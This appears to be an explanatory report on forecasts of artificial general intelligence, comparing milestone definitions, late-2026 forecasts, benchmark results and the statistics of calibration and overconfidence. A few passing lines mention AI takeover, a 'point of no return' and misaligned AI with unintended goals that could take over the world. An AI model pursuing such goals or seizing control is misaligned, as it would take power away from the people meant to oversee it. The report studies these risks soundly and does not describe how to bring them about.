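# Can artificial general intelligence be built within a few years, and when is a forecast overconfident?

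## What is being asked, and what forecasters now say

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds capable humans across most cognitive work, such as writing, programming, analysis, planning and research. AI researchers took up the goal in the 1950s and have argued ever since about how long it would take. Several leaders of large AI laboratories now expect AGI before 2030, and governments and investors plan around such dates. A few independent forecasters expect AI to take over the research work of AI companies as early as 2027. Others, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, expect no AGI this decade.

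Some of this disagreement is about facts, but a good deal of it comes from people using the same word for different events, or taking a remark about a likely year as a statement of confidence.

### Timelines, medians and likely years

A timeline is a person's probability distribution over the date at which a stated AI milestone arrives. A short timeline puts much of its probability on the next few years, which in this report means up to about 2030. Headlines have no room for a distribution, so forecasters and journalists usually report one number from it, typically the median (the date by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance of having arrived) or the modal year (the single most likely year).

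Suppose a forecaster thinks the milestone has a 15% chance of arriving in 2027, 12% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 8% in 2030 and 6% in 2031, and spreads the rest over later decades. The median falls in 2031. The most likely single year is 2027, even though the forecaster thinks there is an 85% chance that the milestone will not arrive that year.

Real timelines have this lopsided shape, because a milestone can come at most a few years early but can come many decades late. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the forecaster Eli Lifland put the full automation of coding at mid-2027 for his 10th percentile, mid-2032 for his median and 2085 for his 90th. Five years separate the first two dates, and more than fifty separate the last two. (He has since moved much earlier.)

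The best-known case of confusion concerns *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting nonprofit, published in April 2025. While the team was writing it, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained that the team kept 2027 because it was still his modal year and changing it would have been a nuisance. Other members of the team had later dates, and the same post suggested treating the story as an 80th-percentile fast outcome. Calling a year plausible in this sense is a much weaker claim than calling it the median. Newspapers later compared the old modal year with a new median and reported the difference as a retreat. The project fairly objects to this comparison in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, though its medians did also move to later dates during 2025.

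A year in which AGI is merely plausible can still matter for policy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and researchers checked, compares AGI forecasts with military contingency planning. Military planners prepare for events they consider unlikely if the damage would be large enough. Someone who says "we should be ready for 2027" for this reason is not predicting AGI in 2027.

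### Built, used, transformed

Forecasters also differ over which event they are predicting. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three events. First, a system with the capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Second, firms and households use it widely in products and daily work. Third, it measurably changes productivity, labour markets or national security. A computer scientist who says "AGI by 2030" and an economist who says "no major effect on jobs until 2045" can both be right, because the economist is predicting the third event rather than the first.

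People also disagree about how far apart the stages are. Sector-wide productivity gains in American manufacturing came two to four decades after electrification, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Adoption can also be very uneven at any one time. In an exchange on Astral Codex Ten, a software team's technical lead described a job that had become almost unrecognisable in 18 months, while a knowledge worker in a state agency had seen no change over the same period. A forecast quoted on the same blog treats the stages separately. It gives a 25% chance by 2027 of AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, with a separate estimate for how quickly it would spread.

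People who worry mainly about losing control of AI use other end points. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, lists several, including the moment when AI has taken over AI research, the "point of no return" after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, and, separately, a visible takeover by AI.

### Definitions side by side

Most of the dates in circulation refer to one of ten milestones. Two come from Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast and each question has fixed conditions for settling it. One comes from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's repeated survey of AI experts, the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments). Two come from the AI Impacts survey of several thousand AI researchers, which Grace and colleagues published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

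Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, co-founders of Google DeepMind, each have their own definition. Legg's appears in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the one Hassabis gave at Davos in January 2026. The last three milestones come from the AI Futures Project. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) has the plainest wording of the first of these, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) restates the other two.

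| Milestone | What has to be true | Physical work? |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | One system passes a fairly easy Turing test, resolves ambiguous pronouns, does well on the mathematics part of the SAT, and learns an old Atari game from the screen | No |
| First general AI system (Metaculus) | One system passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answers questions across many academic fields, solves interview-level programming problems, and assembles a model car from written instructions | Yes |
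| AGI (LEAP) | AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | No |
| High-level machine intelligence (AI Impacts) | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Yes |
| Full automation of labour (AI Impacts) | For any occupation, engineers could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers | Yes |
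| Minimal AGI (Legg) | An artificial agent can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do | No |
| AGI (Hassabis) | A system shows all human cognitive capabilities, up to the greatest scientists and artists, and physical skill as well | Yes |
| Automated coder (AI Futures Project) | An AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | No |
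| Superhuman AI researcher, SAR (Lifland and colleagues) | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI | No |
| Top-expert-dominating AI, TED-AI (Lifland and colleagues) | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks; it could automate all white-collar work | No |

The human standard for AGI varies widely. Legg's minimal AGI has to match an ordinary person. LEAP's AGI has to beat nine out of ten professionals in each occupation. Hassabis mentioned Einstein, Mozart and Picasso, and said the system has to come up with a breakthrough conjecture itself, not just prove one. Legg calls something like that "full AGI" and expects it three to six years after minimal AGI.

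The forecasts also differ in the range of work they cover. The automated coder and the SAR concern one line of work inside one kind of company, and either could exist while AI was still bad at running a construction site or teaching a class. The AI Futures Project tracks them because it expects an AI that can do AI research to produce everything else soon afterwards. Someone who rejects that inference could accept a forecast of the SAR in 2027 without accepting one of AGI in 2027.

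The milestones also differ in whether outsiders could tell that they had been reached. Metaculus's conditions are the easiest to check. But checkable conditions have to be narrow, and Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes the dates on forecasting platforms earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions. The automated coder and the SAR depend on what a company would prefer to give up, which only its managers could say. Legg proposes a two-step test. The system first has to reach human level on a wide range of ordinary cognitive tasks. Then a team with full access to it spends months looking for an ordinary task at which it fails. If the team finds none, the system counts as minimal AGI.

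Forecasters can also use the same label for different things. An older survey by Müller and Bostrom used "high-level machine intelligence" for machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, a far lower bar than AI Impacts sets for the same term. The AI Futures Project first described an automated coder as AI that replaces a project's entire coding staff. Its later wording, that the company would rather lose its human engineers than the AI, is easier to satisfy, because a company might prefer the AI and still find its engineers useful.

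### How much the wording matters

The AI Impacts survey contains the clearest evidence that wording alone can move a forecast by decades. In its 2023 round, the median date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2047, while for full automation of labour it was 2116. A year earlier, the medians were 2060 and 2164, so both dates moved earlier and the gap between them shrank from 104 years to 69.

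Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. But Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider only feasibility, not adoption, for both milestones. As the survey defines them, the two milestones are nearly equivalent. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see why automating every occupation would become feasible only 69 years later.

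Perhaps the word "occupation" makes people picture a surgeon's or lorry driver's whole job, including the awkward parts, while "every task" stays abstract. Whatever the cause, researchers who answered both ways did not share a settled view. Answers also depended on whether respondents gave a probability for each of several years or a year for each of several probabilities. Sarma and colleagues estimate that framing shifts forecasts by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same. The AI Futures Project concludes that most experts have not thought much about AGI forecasting. That may be too harsh, but a median that moves from 2047 to 2116 when the question asks about occupations instead of tasks is weak evidence against a forecast of 2028 or for one of 2050.

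### Forecasts as of late 2026

The Metaculus figures come from its July 2026 list of questions on AGI, and the LEAP figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Legg's latest figure is from the business magazine Inc. Russia, and Hassabis's is from Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. The Hong Kong news site etnet summarised the *State of AI Report*, an annual survey of the field by the investment firm Air Street Capital, in *2027年AI從「人類的輔助工具」蛻變為「自主決策的實體」*. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026) is the source for the view of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks used in current AI.

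| Forecaster | When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | Late November 2026 | AGI; his earlier figure was for minimal AGI | 65% before 2028, up from 50% |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI; in January he meant all human cognitive capabilities | 2028 or 2029; no probability |
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | SAR: AI researchers alone preferable to the best humans without AI | Likely in 2027, absent a substantial deliberate slowdown |
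| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | TED-AI: better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | November 2026 | SAR | Under 50% in 2027, "but not so far under" |
| *State of AI Report* | 2026 | AGI, with no test attached | 2027; no probability |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | Weakly general AI: four fixed tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | First general AI system: harder tests, including a model car | October 2032 |
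| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | If before 2100, median 2047 |
| Gary Marcus | Mid-2026 | AGI, as Hassabis defined it in January | Not this decade; no probability |
| Yann LeCun | September 2026 | Human-level intelligence | Large language models are not a viable path; no date |

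Several of these forecasts need some arithmetic before they can be compared. LEAP's 2050 is a conditional median. Someone who held both of the experts' median answers would give AGI a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), so their unconditional median would be later than 2050.

The SAR forecast is also conditional on nobody deliberately slowing development. If a forecaster gave a 60% probability to an SAR in 2027 on that assumption, and thought there was a one-in-four chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it, the overall probability would be 45%. The forecaster would then think an SAR in 2027 was likely without a slowdown, but less likely than not overall.

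Inc. Russia reported Legg's 65% forecast as "before 2028", while earlier reports had him saying "by 2028", which many people take to include 2028 itself. Counting from the start of December 2026, a 65% chance within 13 months implies about 8% a month if the risk is constant, and a 65% chance within 25 months implies about 4%. The magazine also did not say whether Legg still meant the minimal kind of AGI. It linked the change to a run of AI-assisted results in mathematics and physics, above all a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude. The proof had passed its main technical checks by 27 November, but the Clay Mathematics Institute had not yet recognised it. Under the standard Hassabis set in January, the proof would not establish AGI, because it would count as solving a problem.

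Hassabis has brought his AGI forecast forward twice in 2026. In January he expected AGI in five to ten years, in May around 2030, and by October in two to three years. Marcus contrasts the January and May forecasts and agrees with the January one. Hassabis's definition of AGI may have loosened between forecasts, since Tom's Guide does not report one for October. He has also acknowledged that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take the subject seriously, so his dates are partly advocacy. He gives no probability for them that anyone could later score.

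The forecasts differ partly because they were made at different times. LEAP's experts answered in April and May, and the Metaculus figures are from July. The November forecasts came after a report by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, on how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. That evidence is hard to check because Anthropic redacted the most important parts, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author Ramez Naam uses workplace data from OpenAI and Google to dispute the fast forecasts. Nobody yet knows how LEAP's panel would answer after reading METR's report or Naam's argument.

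Some forecasters who seem to disagree do not contradict each other. Marcus denies that AI will have every human cognitive capability by 2030, while Lifland's team forecasts a machine that does AI research, so both could be right. Marcus does contradict the forecast Hassabis made in October, provided that Hassabis has kept his definition. The *State of AI Report* gives "2027" without a test, so almost any outcome could count as a success. The same is true when a sceptic says only that current methods will fail and gives no date.

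### Is GPT-6 Astra already AGI?

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The same day, ARC Prize, a foundation that builds tests of general reasoning, published the model's results on ARC-AGI-3. This benchmark consists of small interactive games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of the games. The score measures how efficiently a player completes the levels, against a human baseline of actions, not the share of games solved. Astra's score depended on the harness, the software that passes observations to the model, manages its working memory and carries out its moves. It scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, and 99.9% with a harness that has context-management features designed by OpenAI.

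OpenAI declared the benchmark saturated. ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. By mid-September, executives at OpenAI and Nvidia had claimed that AGI was here, and Legg had called such claims premature, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

ARC-AGI-3 is little help in judging whether most of the definitions have been met. High-level machine intelligence, full automation of labour, Metaculus's harder question and Hassabis's AGI all include physical work, and a score on screen-based games is no evidence that a system can do it. LEAP's AGI and TED-AI cover law, medicine, accountancy and every other profession done mainly at a desk, and nobody can infer performance across all of those from one benchmark score. Ten weeks after Astra's release, Lifland and colleagues, who are among the most bullish forecasters,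 still placed the SAR in the future.

The automated coder is harder to judge from outside, because no benchmark can show whether OpenAI would now rather lose its software engineers than its AI coding tools. Metaculus's weakly general AI is probably the closest to being met. Its language and mathematics items are well within current models' reach, and its Atari item resembles an ARC-AGI-3 game. Someone would still have to run the Turing test and show that a single system can do all four.

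The choice of harness does matter for minimal AGI. In the second step of Legg's test, a team searches for an ordinary cognitive task that people can do and the system cannot. With the Standard harness, the team could start with unfamiliar games, where Astra falls well short of the human baseline, although the score alone does not show whether it left levels unfinished or only took more actions than people do. With OpenAI's harness, that shortfall almost disappears, and the team would have to look at other tasks. There is a reasonable case for counting the higher score, because Legg's definition refers to an artificial agent, and an agent normally includes the software that manages its memory. ARC Prize uses the lower score as its like-for-like figure because it wants to compare models rather than apply Legg's test.

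But the higher score does not end the search. In April, Hassabis named continuous learning and memory among the unsolved problems, and a gap of 37 points between two ways of managing context suggests that Astra still relied on outside help with at least memory. A team with months to search would presumably start with tasks that last for weeks and depend on what the system learned on the first day. OpenAI has since released a successor, Astra 6.2 (Zvi, *AI #196*), so any such search would now begin with a newer model. Two weeks after Astra's release, Legg said he was still comfortable with 50% for minimal AGI by 2028, which implies that he did not think Astra met his definition.

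## What makes a forecast overconfident

A forecaster is overconfident when they are more certain than the evidence supports. An extreme probability alone doesn't make a forecast overconfident, since an astronomer can have good reason to be more than 99.9% sure of the date of the next solar eclipse. Someone who gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving by the end of 2029 is confident, and so is someone who gives it a 1% chance, but anyone who calls either of them overconfident has to address the evidence.

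### Calibration and sharpness

People who make many forecasts can compare their certainty with what happened. In *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues call a method calibrated if the events it gives probability p occur with relative frequency p. When a weather service announces a 70% chance of rain on 100 days, it should rain on about 70 of them. The service was overconfident if it rains on only 50, and underconfident if it rains on 90.

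A forecast can be calibrated and still be poor. A weather service that knew only that it rains on 30% of days could forecast a 30% chance of rain every morning and be perfectly calibrated. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) reports a simulation with the same result. Over 10,000 rounds, forecasters predicted a quantity that varied around an average, which also changed from round to round. One forecaster knew the current average each time, while a "climatological" forecaster knew only the long-run pattern and gave the same forecast every round. Both passed the standard check for calibration, but the climatological forecaster's ranges were about 40% wider.

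In *Probabilistic Forecasting*, Gneiting and Katzfuss (2014) advise forecasters to give the narrowest, or "sharpest", distribution that is still calibrated, based on the information available to them. An AGI forecast is therefore overconfident if its distribution is narrower than the evidence supports. A distribution wider than the evidence requires is a less embarrassing fault, but it still wastes information.

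### The kind of overconfidence that applies to dates

Psychologists have used one word for several different mistakes. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, separate them:

- Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did. A student believes she got five quiz questions right when she got three.
- Overplacement is wrongly ranking yourself above others. A student thinks she came top when half the class beat her.
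- Overprecision is being too sure that your belief is accurate. Researchers ask people how long the Nile is, for example, and have them give a range that they are 90% sure contains the answer. Such ranges contain it less than half the time.

Overconfidence about when AGI will arrive is a form of overprecision, which Soll, Palley and colleagues, in *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, describe as concentrating too much probability around a favoured answer, given how accurate one really is. Someone who puts 80% on AGI arriving between 2027 and 2030 may be doing this, and so may someone who puts 80% on 2045 to 2060. A yes-or-no question such as "AGI by the end of 2029?" has no range to make too narrow, so overprecision there means giving a probability too close to 0% or 100%.

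Overestimation and overplacement matter less here, but they can still affect a forecast. The head of a laboratory may overestimate its chance of success, and a forecaster who gives other experts no weight may be overplacing his own judgement. Moore and Healy found that on hard tasks people overestimate their own scores yet wrongly believe they did worse than others, while on easy tasks both errors reverse. Overprecision is more consistent. Researchers have made it larger or smaller by changing how they ask the question, but they have not reversed it. AGI forecasters therefore have some reason to widen their ranges. They can't infer from this research how much to widen them, since nobody has shown that errors about rivers and quiz scores match errors about AGI, or where the middle of the range belongs.

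### Scoring three forecasts

A scoring rule turns a probability and an outcome into a penalty, so lower is better. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Here are both scores for three forecasts of AGI by the end of 2029.

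| Forecast | Brier, AGI comes | Brier, it does not | Log, AGI comes | Log, it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 1.20 | 0.36 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | 0.01 |

The forecaster who said 1% receives the largest log penalty in the table, 4.61. A near-certain "no" risks as large a penalty as a near-certain "yes", though people tend to treat a flat "no" as the cautious answer. A Brier score can never exceed 1, so forecasts of 1% and 0.1% receive nearly the same score, whereas the log penalty has no upper limit and is infinite for a forecaster who says 0% and turns out to be wrong.

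Both rules are "proper", which means forecasters minimise their expected penalty by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 30% chance can expect a log penalty of 0.61 if they report 30%, 1.39 if they report 1% and 1.64 if they report 90%. A rule whose penalty was simply the distance between forecast and outcome would not be proper, because the same person would minimise their expected penalty by reporting 0%.

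Under the log rule, a forecast of 30% has a lower expected penalty than either 1% or 90% whenever the evidence warrants a probability between about 9% and 64%. To improve on 30%, the 1% forecaster therefore has to justify a probability below about 9%, and the 90% forecaster has to justify one above about 64%.

### Probabilities as yearly rates

A hazard rate is the probability that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened yet. If the rate h stays constant, the chance that the event has not happened after n years is (1 − h)ⁿ. A total probability p over n years therefore corresponds to a yearly rate of h = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n).

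A 50% chance of AGI between the end of 2026 and the end of 2029 means a chance of about 21% a year, and a 90% chance means about 54% a year. The 30% forecast comes to 11% a year and the 1% forecast to 0.33%. The rate does not have to be constant. For example, 10% in 2027, 20% in 2028 and 31% in 2029 also give about 50% overall. But someone who expects a lower rate at first has to expect a higher one later to reach the same total.

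Steady improvement in AI is not enough to support a 21% chance of AGI each year, because it doesn't show how far there is to go. The forecaster also needs some account of what AGI requires that current systems lack, and of how quickly systems have been acquiring such abilities. Given that account, 21% is not excessive, since it still leaves about a four-in-five chance each year that something is missing.

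A forecaster who gives AGI a 54% chance of arriving each year thinks it will probably arrive within twelve months. An engineer might be this confident about a product that already works in the laboratory and has a short list of known defects. The remaining 10% has to cover everything that could delay AGI past 2029, including a missing idea, a chip shortage, a war or a deliberate slowdown. A one-in-eight chance that governments or companies will halt the work for long enough would exceed that 10% by itself.

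A 1% chance of AGI by 2029 works out to about 0.33% a year over three years. If that rate stayed constant, the median arrival date would be about 200 years away, which few sceptics believe. A sceptic who gives this forecast but also expects AGI this century must think the rate will rise steeply later, and should have a reason why the rise cannot start sooner. The right kind of evidence would show that AGI depends on a component nobody knows how to build, and that building it would take more than three years even if somebody had the idea tomorrow.

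### Why one outcome cannot settle it

If 2029 ends without AGI, a forecaster who gave it a 90% chance of arriving by then can truthfully reply that one in ten such forecasts should fail. A single miss is evidence that 90% was too high, but not proof. Suppose that 90% forecasts from one kind of forecaster come true 90% of the time, and those from another kind only half the time. An observer who initially thought a forecaster equally likely to be either kind should, after one miss, be 83% sure that the forecaster is the less reliable kind.

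A forecast can also turn out wrong and still have been justified, because justification depends on the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind it, which anyone can examine before the outcome is known. A forecaster might give AGI a 10% chance of arriving within a few years after a fair reading of everything known in 2026, and that forecast would still be justified if AGI arrived in 2028. Another might say 90% because of a spreadsheet error, and would be right only by luck if AGI arrived that year through a discovery the spreadsheet left out.

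A single result is weak evidence of how well calibrated a forecaster is, but a long record normally makes up for this. Sarma and colleagues give several reasons why AGI forecasters lack such a record. AGI would be a one-time event and has not occurred, so no one has a record of predicting it correctly. Older predictions whose dates have passed were mostly informal, with vague targets that nobody tracked. Success on short, well-specified questions may not carry over to AGI. A forecaster could be well calibrated on whether an AI system will pass 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, by a certain year, and badly calibrated on when AI will reach human-level general intelligence.

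AI researchers know the field but have no special training in forecasting, while superforecasters are good at forecasting but usually do not know the field. There are no data on how much weight each group deserves. Agreement within a group is weaker evidence than it may seem, because forecasters and laboratories share social networks and may share errors. Ten similar forecasts from people who read each other's work could amount to only two or three independent opinions.

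Forecasts can also affect the events they predict. Optimistic ones attract money and talent to AI, and alarming ones may bring regulation. Sarma and colleagues cite Moore's law, the prediction of steady growth in the number of components on a chip, which became a target for the semiconductor industry. If a forecast of AGI by 2029 led governments to delay AGI until 2032, the forecast would score badly even if it had described the technology correctly.

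### Likely premises and multiplied stages

Arguments about AGI often have several steps. Someone arguing for a short timeline might claim that computing power will keep growing, that it will keep producing better systems, that those systems will learn to do AI research, that their research will speed up progress enough, and that nobody will stop the process. If each step has an 80% chance of being true and the steps are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A reader who agrees with each step may think the conclusion is likely, even though this route to it probably fails. For all five steps to have a 90% chance of being true, each would need a probability of about 98%.

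Sceptics can make the same mistake. A sceptic might argue that AGI needs a missing idea, that nobody will find it by 2029, and that no amount of computing power can replace it. If these three claims are independent and each is 80% likely, the argument supports only 51% confidence in its conclusion. To support 99% confidence, each claim would have to be about 99.7% likely.

A failed argument for a conclusion is also not evidence against it. The 33% is the chance that one route to AGI works. If AGI had a 10% chance of arriving some other way when that route failed, the total chance would be about 39%.

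Multiplying can also mislead in the other direction, because the steps are rarely independent. The AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this error the "multiple-stage fallacy". Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes his main point, that each later stage needs a conditional probability, estimated as if every earlier stage had already succeeded. Yudkowsky's example was Nate Silver's estimate of Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination. He suspected that Silver had judged the late stages using his original opinion of Trump instead of the opinion he would have held after watching Trump get through the early ones.

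The correct formula for three stages is P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B), and the conditions can matter a lot. For example, suppose there is an 80% chance that current AI methods are basically sound. If they are, each of the five steps above has a 95% chance of succeeding, and if they aren't, each has a 20% chance. Each step on its own still has an 80% chance. But success at one step makes it more likely that the methods are sound, and therefore that the other steps will succeed. The chance that all five succeed is 62%, nearly double the 33% you get by multiplying 80% by itself five times.

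The success of one step can also make a later step less likely. If AI does learn to do AI research, governments may become more willing to stop it, so "nobody will stop the process" could be less likely than it looked at the start. Another mistake is to list a step as necessary when AGI could arrive without it. Purely cognitive AGI, for example, would not require dexterous robots.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* explains why long lists persuade people. Few readers object to moderate probabilities because they sound reasonable, but multiplying many slightly low estimates gives a tiny product. If ten independent steps each have an 80% chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is 11%. The reverse trick is to list many routes to AGI. Five independent routes with a 20% chance each give a 67% chance that at least one works. But if all five depend on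 the same missing ability and succeed or fail together, the chance is still 20%. Anyone who offers such a calculation should say what the steps or routes have in common.

### The case for wide distributions

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that most people should spread their forecasts over a wide range of dates, rather than hold short or long timelines, because experts continue to disagree. A forecaster with a narrow range has to believe that equally well-informed people have almost no chance of seeing the matter more clearly than he does, even though among equals they would do so half the time.

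Ord also points out that well-known forecasters are less certain than their reputations suggest. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's median for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030, but his 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord himself forecasts transformative AI, which he loosely defines as AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it were misaligned, meaning that it had goals its makers did not intend. His median is 2038, and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years away.

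The argument is strongest against forecasts like one Ord quotes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In early 2025 Amodei wrote that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would come "almost certainly no later than 2030". If "almost certainly" means 95%, this implies about a 39% chance of arrival each year for six years. Amodei would need evidence strong enough to explain why so many informed people expect a longer wait.

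Log scores give some support to Ord's advice. The average of the 90%, 30% and 1% forecasts is about 40%, which would receive a penalty of 0.91 if AGI came by the end of 2029 and 0.52 if it did not. The three forecasters' own penalties average 1.97 and 0.89. An averaged forecast's penalty is never larger than the average of the individual penalties. Combining the forecasts therefore does better, on average, than picking one at random, though this is no reason to combine them for someone who can tell which expert to trust.

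A wide distribution still takes a side on the near term. Ord puts about 10% on the first three years, or roughly 3.5% a year. On a question about the next three years, he would therefore score as the mirror image of the 90% forecaster, with a penalty of about 2.30 if the event happened and 0.11 if it did not. He is uncertain about the decade but fairly confident about the next few years. (His milestone is also more demanding than AGI, which makes a low early probability easier to defend.)

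The main objection is that a wide distribution can ignore evidence or rest on too little of it. The climatological forecaster was never overconfident but ignored that day's conditions. In Yudkowsky's 2021 dialogue *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a character called Humbali makes a related mistake. The roboticist Hans Moravec had predicted strong AI for 2010 by estimating when supercomputers would match the brain's processing speed, and Humbali insists that a humble forecaster should centre a broad distribution on that date. Yudkowsky replies that the comparison with brains is such weak evidence about AGI that nobody should centre a forecast on it. He mocks "dignifiedly wide Very Serious probability distributions" whose medians come from bad reasoning, because the width only makes them harder to refute.

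Yudkowsky objects more to the choice of centre than to the width of the range. In the same dialogue he says that the possibilities probably won't narrow until AGI is quite close, which is not far from Ord's position. Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors report, a leading forecast of the early 2020s that centred AGI on the 2050s, is a later example that fits his complaint less neatly. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits the report with foreseeing much of the AI boom but considers that date no longer plausible. AGI has not arrived, so no outcome has refuted the forecast. Still, Sarma and colleagues note that models of this type are highly sensitive to their inputs, such as the computing capacity of the human brain, for which estimates differ by orders of magnitude. Those inputs need defending even when the resulting forecast is broad.

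Ord's curve may also be wide partly because it mixes different events. His essay *Broad Timelines* offers several possible thresholds for transformative AI, including the ability to take over from humanity, a doubling of technological progress and the permanent unemployability of half the population. A commenter on the LessWrong copy replied that these could happen years apart and would need three separate distributions. Another commenter accepted the wide distribution but thought most people should still work on preparing for an early arrival.

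Ord partly agrees about preparation. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded in July, he said that some of his colleagues are overconfident about short timelines but that governments make a bigger mistake by neglecting short timelines. Disagreement among experts is a good reason to start with a wide range of dates. A forecaster who then narrows that range should be able to name the evidence that other experts have missed or misread.

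### Two forecasts put to the test

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 written debate with the AI researcher Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen reports that Demski gives around a 50% probability to "fast unbounded recursively self-improving general intelligence by 2029". Benson-Tilsen adds the caveat "if I understand correctly". Yarrow Bouchard, a sceptic of near-term AGI, wrote in 2025 that there is "essentially no chance" of AGI by 2032 and put the probability at significantly less than 0.1%.

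Demski's 50% forecast could still be overconfident, even though 50% is the least confident answer to a yes-or-no question and earns a log penalty of 0.69 whether or not the event happens. Over four years, it implies about 16% a year for an event much more demanding than AGI, because the system also has to improve itself quickly and without an obvious limit. If Demski thought there was an 80% chance that AGI would lead to this in time, he would need to give AGI itself at least a 62% chance, or about 22% a year. He would also need a reason to think that AGI leads so reliably to rapid self-improvement.

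The forecast is less stable than it looks when given as a single number. Demski says that his timelines have depended heavily on whom he talked to last. His median for superintelligence is decades away after talking to Benson-Tilsen and less than ten years away after talking to Kokotajlo. He is unusually honest about this, but if he can predict that a conversation will move him without telling him anything new, he should allow for that beforehand. If the same facts left him at 50% after one conversation and 15% after another, an average of about 33% would describe his opinion better than either.

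If the yearly rate stayed at 16% and one of the four years passed without the event, the chance for the remaining three would fall to about 41%. Demski could reasonably stay at 50% only if that year had brought evidence for a higher rate.

Bouchard's forecast implies that the chance of AGI is less than 0.014% a year, or about one in 7,000. The figure is this low partly because Bouchard defines AGI strictly, as a system that thinks, plans, learns and solves problems as humans do, and that learns from as little data as a person needs. A system could do most office work and still fail the last condition. The strict definition makes a low number more reasonable, but the number does not apply to AGI in the broader sense.

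Bouchard is also "upwards of 95%" confident in the estimate, which is hard to reconcile with an upper limit of 0.1%. Suppose the confidence is exactly 95%, leaving a 5% chance that the reasoning is wrong. If AGI by 2032 had a 10% chance in that case, this possibility alone would add 0.5 percentage points to the overall probability, five times Bouchard's limit. To stay below 0.1% overall, Bouchard would have to give AGI less than a 2% chance even if the argument against it were wrong.

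Bouchard would also need very strong evidence. To move from an illustrative starting probability of 10% to 0.1%, he needs evidence about 110 times as likely if AGI is not coming by 2032 as if it is. His case rests mainly on the weaknesses of current language models and on other people's failed predictions. But AI systems seven years before AGI would presumably still have serious weaknesses, so finding them in 2025 cannot be anywhere near 110 times as likely without AGI by 2032 as with it. To move from 10% to 50%, Demski would need evidence only nine times as likely if AGI is coming by then as if it is not. Ordinary evidence could be that strong, although he would still have to show that it is.

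Bouchard compares the odds of AGI with those of Jill Stein, the Green Party politician, winning the 2028 US presidential election. A forecaster can justify a tiny probability for Stein because there have been dozens of presidential elections and everyone knows how the winner is chosen. Nobody understands the route to AGI nearly as well. A sceptic who accepted all of Bouchard's objections could still say 3%. The log penalty for that forecast would be only 0.03 if AGI failed to arrive and 3.5 if it did, compared with at least 6.9 for Bouchard's forecast if AGI arrived.

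## How earlier forecasts turned out, and what base rates follow

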